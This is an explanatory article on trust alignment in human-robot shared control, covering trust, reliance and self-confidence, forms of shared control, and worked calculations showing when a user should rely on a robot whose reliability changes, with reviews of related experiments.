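# Trust Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction: Why a User's Trust Should Track a Robot's Actual Reliability in Shared Control

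## Trust, reliance and shared control

Trust alignment, a design goal in human-robot interaction, means that a person's trust in a robot matches how well the robot is performing at the time. It concerns shared control, in which a person and a robot both influence a task. The person keeps deciding how much to leave to the robot, based largely on trust. Someone who trusts the robot too much will tend to leave too much to it, while someone who trusts it too little will tend to take over work it does well.

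Suppose an operator drives a small wheeled robot through an obstacle course in another building, watching through the robot's camera. In autonomous mode, the robot steers itself between the boxes. In shared mode, she steers with a joystick, and the robot's software adjusts her commands when she comes close to an obstacle. She can switch modes at any time. Over the first half of the course, the robot chooses the correct side to pass a box nine times in ten. Then the light gets worse, and for the rest of the course it chooses correctly only six times in ten, with no alert on her screen. The software that prevents collisions still works as well as before.

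### Four quantities in one run

Reliability is the probability that the robot does its part correctly under the present conditions. For route-finding, it is 0.9 in the first half and 0.6 in the second, whatever the operator thinks of it. Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018) point out in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers have usually treated reliability as a constant error rate and analysed averages over a session. If the two halves have the same number of boxes, the average for this course is 0.75, which doesn't match the robot's reliability in either half.

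An operator relies on a robot when she leaves all or part of the control to it. An observer can see this behavior in the record of mode changes. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, defines trust as an attitude, in this case the operator's attitude that the robot will help achieve her goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Self-confidence is her estimate of how well she would do the task without the robot.

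When the light changes, the robot's reliability drops at once and the other three stay the same. Her trust drops after she has watched the robot make a few wrong turns, but her reliance may not change. If she knows she is a clumsy driver, she may leave the robot in autonomous mode because she expects to do worse herself, while a practised driver with the same trust takes the joystick.

The comparison between trust and self-confidence has some experimental support. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which the difference between the two was the only predictor of reliance. They also describe an experiment with a higher level of automation that failed to reproduce an earlier result of this kind, so the comparison is only a reasonable first approximation. In two of the studies they review, self-confidence did not fall when the automation became less reliable, which is a good reason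 to treat it separately from the user's opinion of the machine. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) modelled trust, self-confidence and reliance as separate variables, and trained and validated the model on data from 340 participants.

Lee and See found that researchers variously define trust as an attitude, an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or even the state of being at risk. They organised these definitions with a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust the robot but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because changing modes takes more effort than it saves. A researcher who equated trust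 with use would wrongly record low trust in both cases.

Robotics researchers still use the word "trust" in different ways. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, for instance, equates trust with "willingness to rely", which Lee and See class as an intention. Evidence supports the stricter separation of trust from reliance. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) found that feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people allocated control independently of their trust.

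A more radical objection is that trust explains nothing. Critics cited by Lewis and colleagues call it an unfalsifiable "folk model", because researchers have applied the word to so many different tasks and effects. Many studies relate the machine's reliability directly to the operator's use of it, without measuring trust. Lewis and colleagues accept that trust is a useful concept only if it helps to predict use, and that it can do so only if it also depends on something besides reliability. Lee and See propose that trust rests on performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The evidence for process and purpose is weaker, mostly correlations between questionnaire answers and use. If Lee and See are right, alignment is harder, because an operator who trusts the robot for its purpose has little reason to trust it less when a change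 in the light makes it less reliable.

### Forms of shared control

The example combines two forms of shared control. The first is mode switching between the autonomous and shared modes. The second is blended control within the shared mode, where the operator and the robot steer at the same time.

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished shared control from traded control in 1978, according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). A human and a computer share control when they work on one task at the same time, and trade it when they work on the task at different times. Strictly speaking, then, mode switching is often trading, and de Winter and colleagues object that even specialists use "shared control" to cover it. The broad sense of the term is more convenient for questions of trust because in both situations the user has to decide how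 much to leave to the machine, although the exact decision depends on the form of control.

In mode switching, the user decides which mode to run and when to change it. Each change is a discrete choice that the system logs. Some systems take away part of this choice. Emergency braking in a car, for example, can activate by itself and override the driver, regardless of how much the driver trusts it.

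In blended control, software combines the two commands at each instant, often as a weighted sum. If *h* is the human's steering command, *r* the robot's, and *a* a weight between 0 and 1, the vehicle executes

(1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *r*.

With *a* at 0.3, a user who steers 10 degrees left while the robot steers 10 degrees right gets a turn of 4 degrees to the left. When the software sets the weight, the user controls only her own command. She can go along with the robot's steering or steer harder to cancel it, and no button press marks when she stops relying on the robot.

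In haptic shared control, motors in the joystick or steering wheel push towards the course that the robot has computed, and the user feels the push. The vehicle still follows the position of the handle, whereas blending breaks that direct link. The user decides how far to yield, and can loosen their grip to leave more to the robot or push back to regain control. Virtual fixtures, which confine the user's movements to a safe region or path, can also work through such forces. In robotic surgery, for example, they can guide a surgeon's needle during suturing.

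One vehicle may combine several forms of control. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver who feels guiding forces on the steering wheel while adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. That driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. Warnings and advice fall outside shared control because the human alone decides and acts. A computer that stabilises a military aircraft no pilot could fly unaided also falls outside it, because the pilot and computer do different tasks.

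The term "shared control" dates back to the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Shared Control/Autonomy* by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues. Engineers there wanted help with remote operations in space, where signal delays and poor perception ruled out direct control. "Shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Hagenow and colleagues surveyed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, of which 32 used input blending, 14 used virtual fixtures and 12 used traded control, while 44 took the user's input through haptic devices. Simultaneous control is thus a large part of current work, and under it users can rely on the robot to varying degrees. Lee and See discussed reliance as engaging or disengaging the automation, but they acknowledged that this was a simplification.

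### From trust in machines to trust alignment

Research on trust in machines began with conventional automation, such as industrial plants. Muir took accounts of trust between people and applied them to machines. These accounts describe trust through expectations, such as that a partner is technically competent. Lee and See cite Muir's 1987 work for the idea of calibrated trust. Lewis and colleagues summarise experiments in this tradition, in which operators' trust rose while the automation was reliable and fell when it was not. As trust fell, operators went back to manual control more often.

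In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified how people use automation, and their terms are still standard. Use is when operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without properly considering the effect on human performance, which can lead to misuse or disuse by operators.

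The operator who stays in the autonomous mode through the second half of the course, when she would steer better herself, is misusing the robot. Driving by hand through the first half, when the robot was better at it, would have been disuse. Misuse often comes from over-trust, meaning trust higher than the robot's present reliability warrants, and disuse often comes from under-trust, meaning trust that is lower. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* separates three causes. The operator may not realise that she has another mode to choose (a recognition error), she may misjudge how well the robot or she herself would do (an appraisal error), or she may knowingly pick the worse option (an action error), perhaps because she dislikes the joystick. Over-trust and under-trust explain only appraisal errors well, so better-matched trust would help an operator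 who misjudges the robot but would do little for one who has forgotten that she can use the joystick.

In 2004, Lee and See connected the two lines of work by treating misuse and disuse as depending partly on how well trust matches the automation's true capabilities. They concluded that designers should aim for appropriate trust instead of as much trust as possible. They added that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

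Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) applied this idea to robots under shared control in their two-page conference paper, *Robot confidence and trust alignment*. Ideally, they wrote, a user's real-time trust, meaning trust at a given moment of the task, aligns with the robot's performance. They expected this alignment to make the whole system more efficient by limiting under-trust and over-trust, and they described measures of alignment. The "robot confidence" in the title is the robot's own estimate of how likely it is to perform correctly at that moment, which it may show to the user.

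The emphasis on real time came from a joint project between Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Massachusetts Lowell. *Understanding and Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes the project's aim as a model that would estimate a user's trust during the task so that the robot could adjust its interaction. Members of the group doubted that methods from highly structured industrial plants would carry over unchanged to robots in the open world. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues had already shown that drops in reliability affect trust and the timing of mode switches. A single trust rating for a whole run is much less informative when the robot's reliability varies during that run.

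### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe the match between trust and capability. Calibration is how closely the level of trust corresponds to the automation's capability. Resolution is how finely differences in trust reflect differences in capability. It is poor when large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or follows capability from moment to moment (temporal specificity).

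Four imaginary operators on the obstacle course show how these differ. Trust is an attitude and has no natural unit, so using the same 0-to-1 scale for it as for reliability is a convenience.

| Operator | Trust in first half (reliability 0.9) | Trust in second half (reliability 0.6) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | Correct on average; low temporal specificity |
| B | 0.78 | 0.72 | Correct on average; poor resolution |
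| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | Follows the drop in full, but is 0.2 too low throughout |
| D | 0.90 | 0.60 | Aligned |

Operator A under-trusts the robot by 0.15 in the first half and over-trusts it by 0.15 in the second, but these errors cancel in the average. Operators A, B and D all have an average trust of 0.75, which equals the robot's average reliability, so a researcher who looked only at averages would call all three well calibrated. A may have good resolution when comparing robots over weeks of work but not revise that judgement during a run. B revises trust at the right moment, but by only a fifth of the right amount. Since reliability changes during the task, trust can be right in both halves only if it changes at the right time (temporal specificity) and by the right amount (resolution). Operator C shows that these two are not sufficient, because the level of trust must also be right.

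Trust can also be too temporally specific. A robot with a reliability of 0.9 still fails on one box in ten on average. If an operator's trust collapsed at each error and recovered at the next success, it would be tracking outcomes while the robot's reliability stayed the same. "Performance at that moment" therefore has to mean the robot's current probability of success, which neither the operator nor an experimenter can determine from a single turn.

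Functional specificity matters in the example because route-finding gets worse while collision avoidance does not. An operator who lowers her trust in the whole robot may start resisting the corrections in the shared mode, even though they are as good as before. People seem to make this distinction partly. In one experiment that Lewis and colleagues describe, distrust after a fault spread to other functions under the same subsystem but not to independent subsystems. Resolution also varies from person to person. Lee and See cite several studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's changed relatively little.

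## Why trust should follow the robot's performance from moment to moment

An operator with aligned trust has a good idea of how likely the robot is to do its part in the next stretch of the course. In mode switching, she needs this estimate to decide who should drive that stretch. (When both steer together, she yields control gradually and has no single point at which to switch.) Under a few simplifying assumptions, arithmetic is enough to work out the best decision and how much worse the result would be if her trust were wrong.

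### When to leave the driving to the robot

Suppose a task is divided into segments. Either the robot or the user drives in each segment, which ends in success or failure. Let *r* be the robot's reliability (its probability of success) in the coming segment and *h* the user's success rate when she drives by hand. If all failures are equally bad, she should rely on the robot when *r* is greater than *h*, because the robot is then less likely to fail than she is.

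The robot is worth using when it is more reliable than the user working by hand. At a reliability of 0.75, it is worth using for someone who gets through 60% of segments by hand, but not for someone who gets through 90%.

Failures often differ in cost. If the robot gets stuck while driving itself, the operator may need several minutes to work out where it is, whereas after her own mistake she already knows. Multiplying each probability of failure by its cost gives the expected cost of each choice. The user should rely on the robot when

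(1 − *r*) × (cost of a robot failure) < (1 − *h*) × (cost of a manual failure).

Suppose the user succeeds on 80% of segments when driving by hand, and a robot failure is three times as bad as a manual one. If a manual failure counts as a loss of 1, driving by hand has an expected loss of 0.20 per segment. The robot's expected loss is 3 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is its reliability, and this is lower only if *r* is above about 0.93. A robot with a reliability of 0.90 fails half as often as the user, but its expected loss is 0.30, so she should still drive herself.

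The consequences of failure can also favour using the robot. Lewis and colleagues mention a soldier who may choose to use a robot for bomb disposal no matter how confident he is that he could do the job himself. If he would succeed 99% of the time and the robot only 60%, the robot is forty times as likely to fail. But he should send it if his own failure, which could kill him, is more than forty times as bad as the robot's.

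Meyer's expected value theory of alarms, which Lewis and colleagues describe, compares choices in a similar way. It bases the decision to respond to an alarm on the probabilities of misses and false alarms, and on what would be lost by stepping in or by leaving a fault uncorrected. Lewis and colleagues also report that people are less willing to use automation when bad consequences are more likely, so their choices seem to change in roughly the right direction.

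### A run of 100 segments

Suppose a robot has to complete a course of 100 segments. Its reliability is 95% in 70 of them and 50% in a block of 30 in the middle, where the light is poor. The user would have an 80% chance of success in any segment, and all failures are equally bad.

A user whose trust exactly tracks the robot's reliability lets it drive the 70 good segments and drives the other 30 herself. She can expect 70 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.80 = 90.5 successes. If she left the whole course to the robot, she could expect 70 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.50 = 81.5, and if she drove it all herself, 80. Switching drivers at the right places therefore gains her nine successes over leaving everything to the robot.

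The robot's average reliability over the run is 0.815. A user whose trust stays at 0.815 throughout is perfectly calibrated on average, but because 0.815 is higher than 0.80, she never takes over. She gets 81.5 successes, nine fewer than she could have had, and loses all nine in the dark block. Her trust would be good enough for choosing one driver for the whole course, but not for deciding when to take over.

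Trust that follows the robot's performance with a delay still does better than trust that never changes, provided the delay is short. People usually revise their trust only after they have seen some outcomes, so suppose the user takes 10 segments to react to each change. She loses 3 successes by leaving the first 10 dark segments to the robot and another 1.5 by driving the first 10 segments after the light improves, which leaves her with a total of 86. Each further segment of delay lowers the total by 0.45. With a delay of 20 segments she gets 81.5, the same as someone who never reacts. With a delay of 30, she relies on the robot through the whole dark block, drives the next 30 segments unnecessarily, and gets 77, which is less than she would have got by driving the whole course.

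How much delay a user can tolerate depends on how often the robot's reliability changes. If the 30 dark segments came in three separate blocks of 10, the average reliability would still be 0.815, but a delay of 10 segments would lose 13.5 successes instead of 4.5.

A user can avoid some of the delay if she knows what the robot's reliability depends on. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a position paper without an experiment, uses the term "justified trust" for confidence in robots that can do what people expect of them and communicate enough for people to understand their behaviour. Someone who trusts every robot at 0.95 is aligned with this one until the dark block, but only by luck, and the darkness gives her no reason to lower her trust. Someone who knows that the robot navigates by camera can lower her trust as soon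 as it gets dark, before the robot has made a mistake. Until conditions change in this way, lucky trust and justified trust lead to the same choice.

Delay matters even more if a robot failure causes three times as much loss as a manual one. The table gives the expected loss from each way of using the robot, measured in manual failures.

| User | Expected successes | Expected cost when robot failures cost three times as much |
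|---|---|---|
| Follows reliability exactly | 90.5 | 16.5 |
| Reacts 10 segments late | 86.0 | 30.0 |
| Always relies on the robot | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Never relies on the robot | 80.0 | 20.0 |

The robot should still drive in the good segments, because 0.95 is just above the new threshold of 0.93. But the user who reacts 10 segments late now does worse than someone who never uses the robot. Of her 13.5 units of extra loss, 13 come from leaving the robot in control for too long when the light fails, and only 0.5 from waiting too long to hand control back to it. With losses like these, it is far more important for trust to fall quickly than to recover quickly. Even a three-segment delay at each change makes the robot not worth using.

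If a user's trust stays at the average of 0.815, it is now always below the threshold, so she never relies on the robot. Her loss is only 3.5 units more than it would be with exact alignment. The same level of trust made her rely on the robot too much when failures were equally bad, but here it makes her rely on it too little.

### How exact trust has to be

In this arithmetic, trust means the user's estimate of *r*, and self-confidence means her estimate of *h*. If costs are equal, she relies on the robot when her trust is higher than her self-confidence.

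Suppose her self-confidence is correct at 0.80, but her trust is 0.85 in the good segments, which is 0.10 too low, and 0.20 in the dark ones, which is 0.30 too low. She still gets 90.5 successes because her trust is on the correct side of 0.80 both times. An error in trust changes her choice of mode only if it puts her trust on the wrong side of that threshold.

When a user's trust falls on the wrong side of her own success rate *h*, she loses the difference between *h* and the robot's reliability *r* in each segment, however wrong her trust is. If *r* is 0.81 and *h* is 0.80, she loses only 0.01 successes per segment by refusing to use the robot, even if her trust is zero. Her trust can only be on the wrong side of *h* if it is off by at least the difference between *r* and *h*, so the loss per segment is never greater than the error in trust. A user who knows her own success rate and is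 never wrong about the robot by more than 0.05 can't lose more than 0.05 successes per segment on any task where all failures are equally bad. This limit on the loss is the best general argument for alignment. Under these assumptions, exact alignment is sufficient for the best result but isn't always necessary.

Making a user's trust more accurate than the current threshold requires can still be useful, because the threshold can change. A trust of 0.85 in the good segments is accurate enough while all failures are equally serious. If robot failures become three times as serious, the threshold rises to 0.93, and the same user would stop using the robot where it is still the better choice.

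Trust also affects how closely people watch a machine. In the last of four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. A user whose trust is 0.99 when the robot's reliability is 0.95 chooses the right mode, but she may look at the camera image too rarely to notice the light getting worse.

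The calculation also assumes that changing modes takes no time or effort. If each change instead cancels out the benefit of one success, taking over for a dark block and handing back afterwards cancels out two. Driving by hand gains 0.3 successes per dark segment, so taking over is worthwhile only if the block is at least seven segments long. During a shorter drop in reliability, the user should lower her trust but still leave the robot in control. Lewis and colleagues describe a model of reliance that allows for some reluctance to switch. The model, fitted to data from people supervising several uncrewed aircraft, includes inertia in changing beliefs and a threshold for shifting between relying on the automation and stepping in.

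Finally, the user has to make the right choice based on her trust. People sometimes rely on automation about as often as it is right, which psychologists call probability matching. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that this close match is less common than a mismatch, because users tend to underestimate the automation's reliability. A probability matcher whose trust exactly matched the robot's reliability would leave 95% of the good segments and half of the dark ones to the robot, and could expect about 85.5 successes. She would do slightly worse than the user who reacts 10 segments late but then switches completely.

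### Why no single reliability figure works for everyone

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon compared studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect automated aid. They estimated that automation must generally be roughly 70% reliable before it helps. Below that level, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. From 12 studies, they estimated that automation starts to help at 65% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The two estimates are close, but the interval is too wide for either to be much use as a design standard.

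Under the threshold rule, a precise universal figure is unlikely because the point at which a robot starts to help depends on how well each person does without it and how serious the failures are. Someone who succeeds half the time gains by relying on a robot that is 65% reliable, while someone who succeeds 95% of the time does worse by relying on one that is 90% reliable. An average over many people and tasks is therefore not enough to decide whether a particular person should rely on a robot. In the 100-segment run, the robot's average reliability is well above 70%, but a user who relied on it throughout for that reason would lose nine successes.

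If users' trust perfectly matched an aid's reliability, they would ignore any aid that was worse than they were, and it could harm their performance only by distracting them. When people with a poor aid do worse than people with none, they are probably relying on it too much or being distracted by it. Ignorance of the aid's flaws can't be the whole explanation, because Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which users had experienced the aid's errors in training or at least knew it was imperfect. The 70% figure probably depends partly on how well trust matched reliability in those studies, and it should be lower for people whose trust is better aligned.

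A reliability figure also depends on what the researcher counts as a success. The aircraft tool is correct when it warns of a real conflict and when it stays silent about two aircraft that are in no danger. When Rein and colleagues counted a large number of these silent successes, the tool's reliability was above their confidence interval, and when they counted none, it was below it. The same problem arises when a robot drives down a long empty corridor, because someone has to decide whether each uneventful metre counts as a success.

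### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee and Moray argued in 1994 that reliance depends on how a user's trust compares with their self-confidence. If so, a user could have exactly the right level of trust and still make poor decisions, which is an objection to the ideal of trust alignment.

Lee's thesis has detailed evidence for the comparison. Operators of the simulated plant could use three automatic controllers or take over by hand, and they rated their trust and self-confidence as they worked. A time-series model that combined these ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the controllers. These figures are high, but some of the explained variance comes from the biases rather than from trust and self-confidence. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results, and showed that the biases corresponded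 to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

Trust alone seems to predict use much less well. Patton collected published correlations between people's ratings of trust and how often they used automation or agreed with it. The weighted average was 0.15, so trust explained only about 2% of the variation in use between people. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The threshold rule predicts a weak relationship, because people with the same trust differ in self-confidence, and differences in trust on the same side of the threshold do not affect use.

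Patton's own experiments fit this explanation fairly well. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a second task, detecting hostile ships, use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest of four levels. In a third experiment, use depended on how demanding people found the work, as well as on changes in the gap between their trust and self-confidence. High workload may therefore be a reason to use a robot even for someone who could do the job better herself.

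In the 100-segment run, inaccurate self-confidence can cancel the benefit of accurate trust. Suppose two users both have exactly the right trust in the robot. One believes she would succeed in 97% of segments by hand, so she never relies on the robot and gets 80 successes. The other believes she would succeed in only 40%, so she always relies on it and gets 81.5. The overconfident user would do better if she trusted the robot slightly too much. If she believed it would succeed in 98% of the good segments, she would hand those over and still drive the dark ones herself.

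The user's ability can also change, so lower trust in the robot is a reason to take over only if she can still do better than it can. Poor light also affects a person looking through the robot's camera. If her success rate in the dark block fell to 0.45, the robot would be the better driver there, even with a reliability of 0.50. A user who correctly lowered her trust but kept her self-confidence at 0.80 would take over and do worse.

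Given this objection, the user needs accurate self-confidence as well as trust that matches the robot's reliability. When only the robot's reliability changes, as in the original run, accurate self-confidence stays the same, so her trust has to change for her to know when to take over.

### What the robot is trying to do

In the model so far, the robot shares the user's goal and either achieves it or fails. But a passenger in an autonomous car may be sure that the car can handle traffic and still suspect that it will take safety risks to arrive sooner. Xie, Bodala and colleagues give this example in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), where they tested whether people's decisions to delegate depend on their beliefs about a robot's intention as well as its capability.

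Researchers recruited 400 people online and paired each of them with a simulated drone. Half believed another person was steering it and half believed it was a robot, but software made the decisions in every case. In a search task, the drone chose between two locations with different weather and different numbers of targets. Participants could let it decide or give up some points to send it where they wanted. In rain, the more capable drones succeeded 83% of the time and the less capable ones never did. The drones also differed in how much risk they took to find more targets. After five rounds in which they saw the results, participants decided whether to delegate mapping and fire-fighting tasks, this time without seeing any results.

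Among the 200 people in the robot group, those who rated the drone as more capable delegated to it more. The effect of the drone's perceived intention depended on the participant's own attitude to risk. People who preferred the riskier option delegated more to a drone they thought was risk-seeking, while cautious people delegated less to it. A statistical model with only the overall trust rating fitted these decisions clearly worse than one that also included capability and intention. Dropping intention alone worsened the fit about as much as dropping both.

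Much of this fits the threshold rule if success means success by the user's standards. Suppose a robot completes its chosen route 95% of the time, but only 80% of the time chooses a route the user would accept. If the two are independent, it does what she wants 76% of the time. If she succeeds 80% of the time on her own, she should drive herself, even though the robot is better at following a route. Trust that follows performance therefore has to account for whether the robot's goals match the user's.

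A single number for trust is less adequate when the task changes, because a robot's skill may carry over to the new task when its priorities do not. Xie and colleagues found some evidence that people make this distinction. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' ratings of a drone's capability changed by 0.14 between searching and mapping, which required the same skill, and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting, which required different skills. Ratings of the drone's preference for risk changed less between searching and fire-fighting (0.16), which both involved choosing how much risk to take, than between searching and mapping (0.22).

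These differences are small, and a preference for risk in an online points game captures only a little of what intention means. Xie and colleagues also predicted delegation from what participants believed about the drone, so this evidence is correlational. Another reason for caution about trust ratings is that people who thought they were working with a person reported more trust than those who thought they were working with a robot, but did not delegate significantly more often.

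### Working together instead of taking turns

Johnson and Bradshaw argue that the goal should be appropriate reliance within joint activity, rather than trust. In joint activity, people and machines depend on each other to get something done. The threshold rule leaves out most of this interdependence because it treats the user as either driving or doing nothing.

Suppose she watches while the robot drives and steps in just in time to prevent 70% of its failures. The success rate is then 0.985 in the good segments and 0.85 in the dark ones. She should let the robot drive the whole course, and she can expect about 94.5 successes, four more than perfect switching would give her. In general, if she prevents a share *c* of the robot's failures, supervising it is better than driving by hand when

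*r* + (1 − *r*) × *c* > *h*.

With *h* at 0.80 and *c* at 0.70, leaving the robot in control is the better choice as long as its reliability is above 0.33. If the user prevents only half of its failures, its reliability has to be above 0.60. A user who considered only who was the better driver would take over in the dark block, although she and the robot could do better together.

Trust still matters in this version, because the share of failures she prevents depends on how closely she watches. If her trust stayed at 0.95 in the dark block, she might relax and catch only half the robot's errors. The success rate there would be 0.75, lower than if she had driven herself. Lower trust would help even though she should leave the robot in control, because it would make her watch more carefully.

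Johnson and Bradshaw are therefore right that trust is a means. Changing a user's trust ratings achieves very little if she still uses and supervises the robot in the same way. But she needs to recognize when the robot has become less reliable to know when to take over or watch it more closely, and aligned trust helps with both decisions.

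## When user and robot steer at the same time

In the shared mode of the obstacle-course example, the operator decides how much to yield to or correct the robot's steering, rather than choosing who drives. She can also treat the robot's steering as a cue about where to go and weigh it against what she sees on the screen. The more she trusts the robot, the more weight she will tend to give that cue.

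### The best weight

Suppose the user and the robot aim for the same point and each misses it by a random amount. Their errors are unbiased (they average zero) and independent (the user's error on one attempt says nothing about the robot's). Let *H* be the variance of the user's error and *R* the variance of the robot's. Variance is the average squared error, and its square root is the typical error in centimetres. If the robot's command has weight *w* and the user's has weight 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

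(1 − *w*)² × *H* + *w*² × *R*.

A larger *w* reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when

*w* = *H* / (*H* + *R*),

and its value there is *H* × *R* / (*H* + *R*). Since the expression is quadratic in *w*, any other weight adds

(error in weight)² × (*H* + *R*)

to the variance.

The table shows the result for a user with a typical error of 2 cm. The robot's error is 1 cm at first and later rises to 4 cm.

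| Robot's error | Weight on the robot | Combined error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.8 (best) | 0.89 cm |
| 1 cm | 0.3 (under-trust) | 1.43 cm |
| 4 cm | 0.8 (unchanged, now over-trust) | 3.22 cm |
| 4 cm | 0.2 (new best) | 1.79 cm |

In mode switching, an error in trust does no harm until it changes the user's choice of driver. When user and robot steer at the same time, any error in trust reduces accuracy, but a small one reduces it very little. Giving the robot a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8 raises the combined error in the first example from 0.89 to only 0.92 cm. A robot that is worse than the user can still help her. One with an error of 4 cm would be the wrong driver in mode switching, but giving it a weight of 0.2 in shared steering reduces her error from 2 to 1.79 cm.

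The user who gives the good robot too little weight still does better than she would alone, but the one who gives the bad robot too much weight does worse than she would alone. In general, the combination beats the user alone as long as the robot's weight is less than twice the best weight. After the robot gets worse, any weight above 0.4 makes the combination worse than the user alone.

Self-confidence matters as much as trust, because the best weight depends on the ratio of the two variances. A user who knows the robot's error is 1 cm but wrongly believes hers is also 1 cm will choose a weight of 0.5, which gives a combined error of 1.12 cm. If she overestimates both errors by the same factor, she will still choose the right weight.

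### Errors that weighting cannot remove

The user and the robot often share a source of error. If a badly mounted camera makes both aim 1 cm too far left, the result is 1 cm off however their inputs are weighted. When errors are only partly shared, the correlation between them changes the best weight. For example, if the user's typical error is 2 cm, the robot's is 1 cm, and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on the robot is 1, so including the user's steering doesn't improve accuracy.

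Delay causes an error that grows with speed. If a robot arm moves at 10 cm per second and acts on a command that is 0.3 seconds old, it is 3 cm behind.

The model also treats the two commands as fixed, although each side reacts to the other. Suppose the arm is 10 cm too far left, and the user and the robot each push hard enough to correct the whole error. The pushes add up, the arm ends up 10 cm too far right, and both may then overcorrect back to the left. Designers of force guidance have to prevent such oscillations. In *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation*, Boulay, Vulliez and Daney (2026) calculated the guiding force within the control loop of the hand-held device, because sending forces over a connection with unpredictable delays could have made the system unstable. They also added damping.

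### Stiffening the arm

With force guidance, the user partly sets the robot's weight by stiffening or relaxing her arm. Suppose the guidance and her arm act like two springs, one pulling her hand towards the robot's target and the other towards her own. Her hand settles where the forces balance, and the robot's weight is the stiffness of the guidance divided by the total stiffness. For a weight of 0.8, her arm should be a quarter as stiff as the guidance. For a weight of 0.2, it should be four times as stiff. To adjust fully to the change in the table, she would have to make her arm sixteen times stiffer.

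People seem to adjust in the right direction. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Human impedance modulation to improve visuo-haptic perception*, asked participants to follow a randomly moving target by bending the wrist while a robotic device tracking the same target pulled on their hand. The main experiment tested 22 people under nine combinations of visual and haptic noise. They stiffened the wrist by tensing opposing muscles, and did so more when the guidance was noisy and less when the target was a blurred cloud of dots. When vision was poor, noise in the guidance no longer had a clear effect.

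Cheng and colleagues explain this with a model in which people minimise effort plus a prediction error, which has the same form as the minimum variance above, *H* × *R* / (*H* + *R*). This model fitted the data better than an older one in which people stiffen whenever their errors grow, which wrongly predicts stiffening when the target is blurred. Another possible explanation for the blur's effect is that participants took the cloud for a larger target that needed less precision. If effort does matter, a tired user may yield to guidance she doesn't trust to avoid the effort of resisting it.

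People treat human partners in much the same way. In *Physically interacting humans regulate muscle coactivation to improve visuo-haptic perception* (2023), Börner, Carboni and colleagues found that people in physically connected pairs stiffened their arms when their partner performed worse and relaxed them when their own view was blurred.

A stiff arm doesn't always mean the user is resisting, though. In *Adapting the visuo-haptic perception through muscle coactivation* (Carboni, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2021), a virtual elastic band connected participants to the target, and tensing the wrist made the band stiffer. With practice, they learned to combine what they felt with what they saw. Cheng and colleagues report that when tensing strengthens the guidance in this way, people tense more as vision gets worse, the opposite of what their own participants did. A robot that inferred distrust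 from a stiff arm would therefore have to account for how tensing affects its guidance.

### Relying on guidance that makes errors

In *Reliance on haptic assistance reflected in haptic cue weighting*, Gibo, Plaisier and colleagues (2018) measured how much weight people give to force guidance when the size of its errors changes. At Delft University of Technology, 16 participants held the handle of a haptic device and reached for a hidden target on a curved wall 25 cm away. A red dash on the screen marked the target's approximate position, with a typical error of 1.6 cm. The device also pushed the hand towards a straight path to its own estimate of the target's position. The force was at most 5 newtons, so participants could override it. This guidance had a typical error of 0.8 cm in some parts of the experiment and 3.2 cm in others.

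The dash and the guidance usually pointed to different places, so the researchers could estimate how much weight participants gave each one from where the hand ended up. After every reach, the screen showed the target's true position and a score. Eight participants also saw text showing whether the guidance's reliability was high or low, while the other eight had to learn this from the results. The guidance had large errors for 100 reaches, small errors for the next 100, and large errors again for the last 50, when the text still falsely showed high reliability.

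All 16 participants changed their weights significantly. On average, they gave the guidance a weight of 0.86 when its errors were small and 0.29 when they were large. Based on how accurate they were with each cue alone, the best weights would have been 0.77 and 0.21, so they relied on the guidance slightly too much in both conditions.

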